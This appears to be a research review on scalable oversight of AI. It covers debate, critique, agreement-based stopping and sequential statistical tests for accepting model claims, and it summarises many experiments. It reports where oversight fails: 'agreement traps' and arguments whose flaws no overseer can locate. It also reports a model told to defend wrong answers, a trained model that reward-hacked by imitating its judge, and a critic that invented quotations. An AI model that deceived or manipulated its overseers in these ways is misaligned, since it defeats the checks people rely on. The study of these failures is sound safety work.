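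These results don't show that settled answers are more reliable than unsettled ones, because the scores include exchanges that ran to the limit. The convergence test was also loose, since a prediction that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 passes even though it is still moving steadily towards the opposite answer. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models acted in good faith and didn't test a deceptive trader.

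### Paying for information

Rewarding whatever changes a person's mind can encourage half-truths. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) imagine a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance, and a seller who knows two relevant facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both would raise it only to 20%. If the seller's pay depends on how useful the information looks to the buyer at first, the seller earns more by withholding the second fact.

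In the Recursive Inspection Protocol, the buyer's AI agent reads an offer before paying for it and can look for more information about whether to buy. That information may also need checking, so the recursion stops at a depth fixed in advance. The agent then makes its decisions from the deepest level back to the original question, keeping all the information it buys along the way. For example, it might learn that raw legumes are toxic and, one level deeper, that boiling removes the toxin. It needs both facts to choose boiled legumes over a less healthy plate of rice.

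Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any comparable one. But the protocol stops at a fixed depth, and reaching that depth doesn't show that the buyer's opinion has settled.

For training AI systems, they propose a separate mechanism that extends market making to other kinds of decisions. Copies of a model add information one after another until a copy predicts a higher reward for staying silent. The person then scores each message by how much it improved their decision, judged using everything they have heard.

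This process can end too early when a true claim takes a lot of resources to defend. In their example, adapted to the bridge, a new hanger design is better than the old one, but an easily made objection makes it look worse. Only a wind-tunnel test could answer the objection, and the test costs far more than choosing the better hanger is worth. The first copy predicts the objection, so it never recommends the new design. The engineer never gets a reason to reconsider and keeps the old design.

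### Stopping when the models agree

Many systems that have language models debate each other end the debate when the models agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to two strong models that have given different answers. The models look for the crux of their disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict. On 620 hard questions that only one of the two strong models had answered correctly, the weaker model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after debates between fixed positions and 19.6% with no help.

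The judge added little to these verdicts. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer 605 of 607 times. More than a third of the agreements must therefore have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". Following the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, although an overseer might not know which model was better.

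In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different language models discussed multiple-choice questions with ten options for four rounds. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions, and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of those (24%). Including the questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer from the start, the total was 586, or 14% of all questions.

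| Subject | Disputed questions that ended unanimously wrong | Accuracy when the models agreed before the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 67.9% |
| Psychology | 33.3% | 83.7% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 82.6% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 94.9% |

Early agreement was therefore wrong about one time in three in law and one time in twenty in mathematics. An overseer who sees only that the models agree cannot tell how reliable the agreement is.

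Discussion can also produce agreement without adding evidence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three copies of a small model that read one another's answers with three copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Depending on the model, discussion raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies worked alone.

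Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters the three copies were worth, using the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ). If the copies' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and they are worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they are worth one. On the questions that had divided them, the copies were worth 1.70 to 2.10 voters after working alone, but only 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of discussion. When three such copies agree after a long discussion, an engineer therefore has little more evidence than one copy would provide.

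The debaters' disagreements may be more useful to the overseer than their final agreement. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that an ideal judge who sees only the points the debaters agree on can't do better on average than one who sees everything they said.

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) apply a similar rule to the judge. They end a debate when an AI judge gives the same answer the highest score in two successive rounds. They hypothesise that this consistency is a sign of correct reasoning. The method helped most when the debaters were small models and the judge was stronger, which is the reverse of the engineer's situation.

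Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, use past debates to estimate how many rounds a group will need to agree. In simulations without real language models, a certificate learned from 15 debates held in all 60 new ones. The certificate concerns whether opinions converge, and the group can still converge on a wrong answer, so better forecasts of agreement don't solve the problem either.

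Wang and colleagues instead add a test calibrated on questions with known answers. They average the models' stated probabilities and keep every answer above a threshold, chosen so that the kept answers include the right one about 95% of the time. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. In the last round, this test flagged 82% of the unanimous errors, but also 32% of the correct agreements. The 95% figure applies to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one answer remains. The calibration questions also have to resemble the new ones, and an engineer may have none that resemble an untried design method.

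## Stopping when enough checks have been passed

The last of these methods, a threshold calibrated on questions with known answers, kept its 95% guarantee only for a round chosen in advance. Ordinary statistical tests have the same weakness, because their stated error rates don't hold if the person running them uses the results to decide when to stop. An overseer who wants to accept a claim after it passes enough checks needs a test designed for stopping based on the results.

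### Looking until the result is good

Suppose an AI judge scores the bridge argument after every reply, and a flawed argument gets a passing score 5% of the time. If the scores are independent, an engineer who continues the exchange until one passes has a 64% chance of accepting a flawed argument within 20 rounds and a 95% chance within 60, compared with 5% for an engineer who checks only one score.

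*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the same mistake in experiments, where researchers sometimes add participants because a result is "almost significant". In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study AI systems that write a program, then test and revise it until the score looks good enough. They prove that if each test in a hopeless attempt has at least some fixed chance, however small, of giving a misleadingly good score, a system that keeps going until it gets one will eventually release a bad program.

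### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets an inspector stop early while still controlling the error rates. After each observation, the inspector calculates how many times more likely the data so far are under one hypothesis than under another. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly accepting and β the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting, the inspector accepts when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects when it falls to β/(1 − α). With both set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

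For example, suppose 99% of samples from a good batch of hanger steel pass a strength test, but only 80% from a bad batch do. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and each failure divides it by 20. Fourteen passes in a row are enough to accept the batch. A failure on the first sample is enough to reject it, but a failure after five passes leaves the ratio at 0.15, so testing continues. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent samples, no test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

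The inspector has to know how often good and bad batches pass. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tried to learn the equivalent rates for debates among three language models. After each round, another model scored how far the three agreed, and Wald's test decided whether they had usefully converged. On school mathematics problems, debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and gave the right answer 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% for five-round debates. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, right and wrong agreements received almost the same scores, so the ratio hardly moved and 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit.

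Rounds of a debate also influence one another. In Morandi's simulations, a test designed for error rates of 5% erred about 1.5% of the time when successive scores were unrelated, and about 7% of the time when their correlation was 0.6.

### Evidence that survives early stopping

Statisticians now have a more general tool, the e-process, which is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the measure's expected value after the next observation is never higher than its current value, whatever the earlier observations were.

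A gambler in a fair game is in the same position. If the gambler starts with £1 and cannot borrow, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, stopping at £20 would turn £1 into more than £1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. In general, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers every moment at once, so it holds no matter when or why someone stops.

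*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) explains that Wald's likelihood ratios are one way to build an e-process. E-processes also cover cases outside Wald's guarantee. For example, *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) samples answers from a language model until one is clearly the most common. The leading answer can change during sampling, so the test tracks the evidence for each possible answer separately. Because an e-process allows stopping at any time, it usually needs more data than a test of fixed length to detect the same effect.

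### Passing checks on a schedule

Zhang and colleagues build an e-process from the checks a person makes on a language model's claim. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser is the overseer and the model is the defender.

1. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap.
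2. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records.
3. The organiser compares the reply with the original records. If the records don't match or the requirement fails, the organiser rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, the organiser multiplies the evidence, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄.
5. The organiser accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects if the rounds run out first.

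The factor q̄ allows for two ways in which a false claim can pass. Let *q* be the highest chance that it passes a check the organiser carries out correctly. With 20 requirements, a schedule with a conflict breaks at least one, so a random check misses the conflict at most 19 times in 20 and *q* is 0.95. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A false claim then fails with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*), which gives

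q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This formula assumes the worst about human mistakes, namely that a bungled check always passes.

The soundness theorem follows from Ville's inequality. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise reduces it to zero. The expected evidence therefore never rises, so the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model outputs. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the probability of passing the next check is at most q̄ after every possible conversation.

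The completeness theorem also uses *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply, for example by citing the right records. A true claim survives a round if the reply is adequate and the organiser checks it correctly, which happens with probability at least *a* × *c*. If the evidence reaches the threshold after *K* passes and the budget allows *K* rounds, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ᴷ.

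The odds that a schedule is conflict-free depend on both the evidence value and how often the model produces bad schedules, so an evidence value of 20 doesn't mean the odds are 20 to 1.

### Sixty checks for twenty requirements

Suppose the organiser wants δ to be 0.05, so the evidence has to reach 20. If the organiser never makes a mistake, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, and 59 passes are enough. If the organiser and the model are each 99% reliable per round, q̄ rises to 0.9505. After 59 passes the evidence is 19.99, so the organiser needs a sixtieth pass.

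That small loss of reliability barely changes the number of checks, but it greatly weakens completeness. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, in one round and about 30% over 60 rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees only about a 30% chance that the organiser accepts a perfect schedule. The true figure may be higher, since a check that goes wrong can still pass. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the number of passes to 91 and cuts the guarantee to 16%.

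A longer review is therefore more likely to reject a perfect schedule as well as a flawed one. The soundness target sets a minimum length and the completeness target sets a maximum, and sometimes no length meets both. To guarantee that a perfect schedule passes a 60-round review 95% of the time, the organiser and the model together can fail in no more than about one round in 1,200.

Random checking is also a poor choice for this schedule. Because the draws can repeat, the organiser makes 60 checks on a list of 20 requirements. Going through the list once would take 20 checks. A schedule with a conflict would then pass only if the organiser made a mistake on the check that exposes it, which happens at most 1% of the time. A perfect schedule would pass at least 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a complete check would settle the claim if nobody made mistakes, though it needs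 its own analysis when people do.

Random checks provide more evidence when a false claim must fail many of them. Throughout the table, δ is 0.05 and both reliabilities are 99%.

| Share of checks a false claim must fail | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,025 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 30% |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |

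The top row applies to the bridge argument, which has one wrong step among 1,000. The engineer would need 3,000 random checks, three times the number of steps.

The bottom row describes a classic test for checking the product of two large grids of numbers (matrices). To check a claim that A times B equals C, a person multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes any error, even in a single entry, at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among such tests, aiming for at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. Five tests meet both targets, while four are too few and six are too many. Putting all the effort into one direct multiplication misses the first target, because the person makes a mistake in the long calculation about 6% of the time. These figures rest on assumptions about mental effort that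 nobody has measured. If the long calculation were half as difficult as assumed, direct multiplication would meet both targets too.

The theorem covers one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises a rejected schedule and tries again, the organiser has to start a new review, and the chances of error add up. A model that submits 20 bad schedules could get at least one accepted up to 64% of the time, the same figure as for the engineer who waits for a passing score. To keep the total chance of error below 5%, the organiser could set δ to 0.0025 for each of the 20 reviews. Each review would then need 119 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule would fall to 9%.

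### Following a suspicion

An organiser who checks only random requirements cannot pursue an entry that looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the organiser make a random check in each round with a probability λ, fixed beforehand, and otherwise ask whatever the conversation suggests. The model sees the question but not how the organiser chose it, so it can't answer honestly only on the random checks.

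Nobody can say in advance how often the organiser's hunches will expose a conflict, so the evidence formula assumes that false claims always pass the questions the organiser chooses. This lowers the chance of catching a conflict from 1/20 to λ/20, where λ is the share of questions picked at random. If half the questions are random, the organiser needs 120 passes instead of 60, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule drops from 30% to 9%. A good follow-up may find a conflict much faster than random checks do, but with the extra passes the guarantee holds even if the follow-ups are useless.

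For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is reliable 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that acceptance takes 332 passes when every question is random and 1,663 when only one in five is. An organiser limited to 20 rounds would reject every schedule, good or bad.

### Simulations with language models

No person has yet used this protocol in a published test. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a looser version with two language models, a defender and a verifier. The defender supported its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier could accept, reject or challenge the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. The main measure was whether answers that the verifier accepted and the defender never changed were right more often than the others.

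They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The table gives the results as Zhang and colleagues later reported them, except for the accuracy figures for Humanity's Last Exam, which come from Sedoc and colleagues.

| Questions | Defender and verifier | Accuracy when accepted unchanged | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
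|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 57.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 36.9% | 73.5% |

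The two papers differ on the first row. Sedoc and colleagues give an accuracy of 84.2% for the accepted answers, or 89.9% when the verifier had to issue at least one challenge before accepting. They got higher accuracy with a simpler method, in which they asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept the answer only if it was the same every time. The kept answers were right 91.5% of the time and covered 72% of the questions, but the method took eight model calls per question instead of about three to six.

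On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest defender by giving Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and telling it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), an increase that could be due to chance.

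None of these percentages can serve as *q*, because the theorem requires a limit that holds for every false claim, and an average over 198 questions doesn't provide one. If Haiku accepts a wrong answer because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it would probably accept the same answer again. So although Haiku accepts 14.9% of wrong answers in one review, we can't assume that two reviews in a row would let through only 2.2%. The verifier also made no random checks and kept no running total of evidence, so the simulations test whether surviving a challenge is a useful signal, not whether the theorems apply to real reviews.

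### Independent evidence in TRACE

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) applies Wald's test to arguments more directly. It presents a format for recording what an AI system claimed, what supported the claim and how the claim held up when challenged. A debate about the claim can end in acceptance, rejection, a decision to defer because evidence is missing, or a finding that further turns add little. Chang and Chang relate these endings to a test in which each turn's audited evidence raises or lowers the odds that the claim is true. The thresholds depend on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one. They state that this test needs the fewest turns on average if each turn's evidence is independent of the others, given whether the claim is true.

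Messages in a debate are rarely independent. Suppose three messages in favour of the bridge each seem to triple the odds that it is safe. If they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27, but if all three rely on the same wind record, the odds should triple only once. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without conditional independence, a test with two such thresholds is in general no longer the best one. Chang and Chang themselves warn that language models trained on overlapping material make correlated errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

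The TRACE result concerns speed and assumes independence. The soundness theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives no guarantee of speed, but its error bound holds under any dependence between rounds as long as *q* and *c* are correct. TRACE has no experimental results yet, so nobody knows how badly dependence would affect its stopping rule in practice.

Chang and Chang also identify claims that no number of turns can settle. Their example is the argument that schools should fund music because pupils who take music lessons do better at mathematics. Every check on the test scores could pass, but no one can tell from the scores alone whether lessons cause the difference, because richer families may pay for both lessons and tutoring. Without further assumptions or an experiment, a debate can justify at most a range of possible effects. Here TRACE defers and names the missing evidence, whereas the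 protocol of Zhang and colleagues could only reject.

### Where a known q can come from

The structure of a task sometimes gives *q*. For the schedule, *q* comes from a complete list of requirements, and for the matrix test it comes from algebra. A proof checker such as Lean makes *q* zero for a formal statement. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues call robust, the conclusion can be wrong only if at least a fixed share of the intermediate answers are wrong, and that share gives *q*.

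Chen and colleagues also treat the case where a low-degree polynomial gives the answer to every question in the task. Two different polynomials in one variable, with degree at most 100, agree at no more than 100 points, so checking one random point out of a million exposes a false polynomial at least 99.99% of the time. Their protocol needs to look up only one true answer, but the guarantee covers only defenders with limited computing power. They show how to convert a database into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement takes this form.

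Open-ended arguments usually lack this structure. Random checks of the bridge argument have a known *q* only for the claim that all 1,000 steps are correct. To know *q* for the claim that the bridge will stand, the engineer would need a list of everything that could bring it down. If the argument's only flaw is that it leaves out corrosion, no check of its steps can expose that flaw, and *q* is 1. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees because there is no usable test of whether such judgements are true.

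The reliability *c* is just as hard to establish. It has to hold for every reply the defender might give, so a good average record of checking entries is not enough.

Cho and Sun use past failures in place of a known *q*. They collect failures that scored well, and count a new score as evidence only to the extent that it beats them. They combine this evidence over successive attempts in an e-process, and release an answer when the e-process reaches the threshold. The error bound holds if, whatever has happened earlier in the run, new failures score no better than the collected ones. In their example, a small model wrote Python programs. A few visible tests supplied the scores, and a larger hidden set determined which programs were correct. The method released fewer wrong programs than simpler stopping rules.

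Small errors in this calibration matter more as the review gets longer. If the assumed distribution of failure scores is off by ε in each round, and a single round can multiply the evidence by at most *M*, then after *T* rounds the error bound grows by a factor of (1 + *M*ε)ᵀ. With *M* = 5 and ε = 0.01, a 5% bound becomes about 8% after ten rounds and 93% after 60. If an engineer calibrates on old bridge arguments, a stronger defender may also make new kinds of mistakes, which could score better than any of the old ones.

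Cho and Sun also prove that, whatever the threshold, a rule's chance of accepting in the good case can exceed its chance of accepting in the bad case by at most the statistical distance between what the overseer sees in the two cases. That distance runs from 0, when the two look identical, to 1, when they never look alike. Accepting 90% of sound arguments and only 5% of flawed ones requires a distance of at least 0.85. With an obfuscated argument, where nobody can locate the flaw, the distance may be close to 0. A rule that accepts 5% of flawed arguments can then accept little more than 5% of sound ones.

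## Experiments on answers that survive challenge

Experimenters who know the right answers can measure how well challenge separates sound answers from flawed ones, but the result depends on the comparison. In one experiment, 74% of a model's computer programs were correct. A weaker judge who read the programs without the critic picked out a set that was 80% correct, while 91% of the programs that a critic approved were correct. The critic's contribution was therefore closer to 11 percentage points than to the 17-point difference between the programs it approved and the full set.

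### Early debates

Several early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a long story, and the judge chose when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had language models debate for a fixed number of rounds. In both, judges answered correctly more often after a debate than after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) also fixed the number of rounds, but included tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

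The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* limited each debate to one statement per side, with no replies. A judge trained on these debates chose the correct answer out of two 77.7% of the time, compared with about 67% for a judge shown no debate. Some of this gain came from quotations from the text hidden from the judge, so the gain doesn't show that the debaters exposed each other's errors.

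### What a critic's approval adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a case closer to the engineer's, in which the judge sees the whole answer. A strong model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. The writer and critic then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

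The critic was allowed to agree, so its approval resembles having "no objection left" under the silence rule. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Strong model / judge | All answers | Critic agreed | Judge accepted the answer alone | Judge accepted after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 74% | 91% | 80% | 89% |
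| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61% | 74% | 71% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, programs | 68% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programs | 65% | 81% | 82% | 79% |

Answers the critic approved were 11 to 26 percentage points more likely to be correct than answers overall. Compared with answers the judge accepted unaided, debate improved accuracy by 5 to 9 points in the first three rows and not at all in the last two. The Opus row understates the benefit of debate because the judge rejected about a third of the correct answers on its own, but almost none after a debate.

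Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's points instead of repeating them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairings.

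The benefit of debate also shrinks as the judge improves. On the main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points in the first pairing. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the lead to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with the stronger Qwen model cut it to 3.3.

Even the best figure in the table, 91%, is an average over one set of programming problems. Critics approved 22% to 53% of the wrong answers they saw, depending on the pairing. In at least 85% of the mistaken approvals that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had checked the answer against its own framing, such as its proposed rule for a puzzle, instead of against the task. A defender that learned to supply plausible framings could get wrong answers approved far more often than the average suggests.

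### How critics and judges went wrong

Critics also objected to 1% to 3% of correct puzzle solutions and 4% to 16% of correct programs. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule and predicted the same row of numbers as the answer. It then misread a 6 in that row as a 7 and declared the solution invalid. The defender quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim.

Another critic traced a correct program by hand and left out the line that updates a counter. It reported that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and it didn't redo the trace when the defender pointed out the skipped line. Elasky and colleagues think false objections are more common for programs because a judge who isn't running the code can easily believe an incorrect trace.

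A correct objection can also fail to persuade the judge. In one debate, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge replied that the program had a special line to handle zero, although it had none, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence. In another debate, both sides correctly said a program was right, but the judge rejected it because of a bug the judge had made up.

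### Critique-resilient correctness

These experiments rely on hidden tests and known solutions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask how to compare models once people can no longer write reliable answer keys. Instead of using an answer key, they judge answers by whether they survive challenge.

Marro and colleagues call an answer critique-resilient if a given set of critics produces no objection that a given overseer upholds within a given budget. The same answer may fail against stronger critics, a more capable overseer or a larger budget. They consider this an advantage because later critics can retest old answers.

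The method is meant for subjects where a wrong answer has a witness, which is evidence of the error that the overseer can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an algebra mistake. It also requires an overseer who never upholds an invalid witness. If both conditions hold, an upheld objection proves that the answer is wrong, but an answer with no upheld objection has only survived the attempts made so far. The method doesn't suit questions of taste, or some claims that a thing exists when nobody gives a way to construct it.

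Critics may also object that an answer is too obscure to check within the budget. Allowing this objection gives up some completeness to protect soundness, because a long answer can fail even if it is right.

The procedure has four steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The question counts only if that answer survives objections from every other model and nobody shows that the question is badly posed.
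2. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote it either accepts the answer or raises an objection with a witness.
3. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each.
4. The remaining models vote on the objection. If they disagree, a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science rules on that objection alone. If the person can't decide, the exchange doesn't count.

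Eight models wrote 352 questions on 44 mathematical topics. Of the 1,897 exchanges that counted, 1,226 ended with a surviving answer. In 1,201 of those, the answer survived because its only critic, the model that had written the question, accepted it straight away. Critics objected in 618 exchanges and won 593 of them, so only 25 answers survived a dispute.

### Correct rankings and false survivors

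DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked highest at answering questions. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o came next, and GPT-3.5 was last. The ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores calculated from part of the data predicted 92% of the remaining outcomes, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators.

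Ranking models by the share of their answers that survive can put them in the right order even when many surviving answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 50%, and the critics expose only a tenth of the errors. Then 99% of the first model's answers survive and 95% of the second's, so the ranking is right, but only 53% of the second model's surviving answers are correct.

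Marro and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in telling whether an answer survived because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error. Their statistical model therefore gives each system a single score for both writing questions and criticising answers.

They also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key. It judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, but agreed with 95% of its critiques. Across the eight models, agreement on critiques ranged from 88% to 96%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, their F1 scores, which are supposed to account for both false objections and missed errors, are almost exactly what they would be if critics never missed an error. The figures therefore seem to show how often an objection was right, and give little information about how many errors the critics missed.

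Another test gives direct evidence that some wrong answers survive challenge. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% when both came from the four strongest models.

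Marro and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that fewer false answers survive as models improve. But by GPT-5.4's count, the four strongest models answered at least 96% of questions correctly, so their critics had few errors to miss. Two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the test can't detect mistakes that the models share. The share of surviving answers that are true is still unknown.

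### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

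In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Participants who judged a debate were therefore only about 8 points more accurate than a coin toss. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Each participant saw just one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also found that debate beat a single adviser.

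Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. An overseer can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also help a weaker model.

### More rounds, more critics

Most of the useful information in the debates run by Elasky and colleagues came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique was therefore nearly as good as the full exchange and required fewer messages.

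Rebuttals can matter more during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

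Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy fell less with a critic than without one, and least when the defender could also reply. However, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the defender had misread the question.

With training, the critic also went from conceding often to conceding rarely, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Under the silence rule, few answers would survive such a critic, whether right or wrong. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text.

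When models discuss a question among themselves, extra rounds soon stop improving their answers much. A pilot in *When Order Matters* (2026) had three models discuss 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, and most of the improvement came by the fourth round. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of six model judges was unanimous in 55% of cases before discussion and 95% after one round. Accuracy barely changed in the main experiment, and every wrong verdict became unanimous.

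Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven model judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels of different models, but did not improve panels of copies of one model. This is consistent with copies sharing blind spots, although the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the result.

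### Planted flaws and false objections

Planting flaws in arguments is the most direct way to measure how much a challenger's silence should raise confidence in them. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 requests for recommendations, each in one version with a false premise and one without. The models caught the false premise 49% of the time and objected to 0.55% of the clean requests. If a challenger had the same rates on arguments about bridges, its silence would raise an engineer's confidence from 80% to only 89%, because it would miss about half the flaws.

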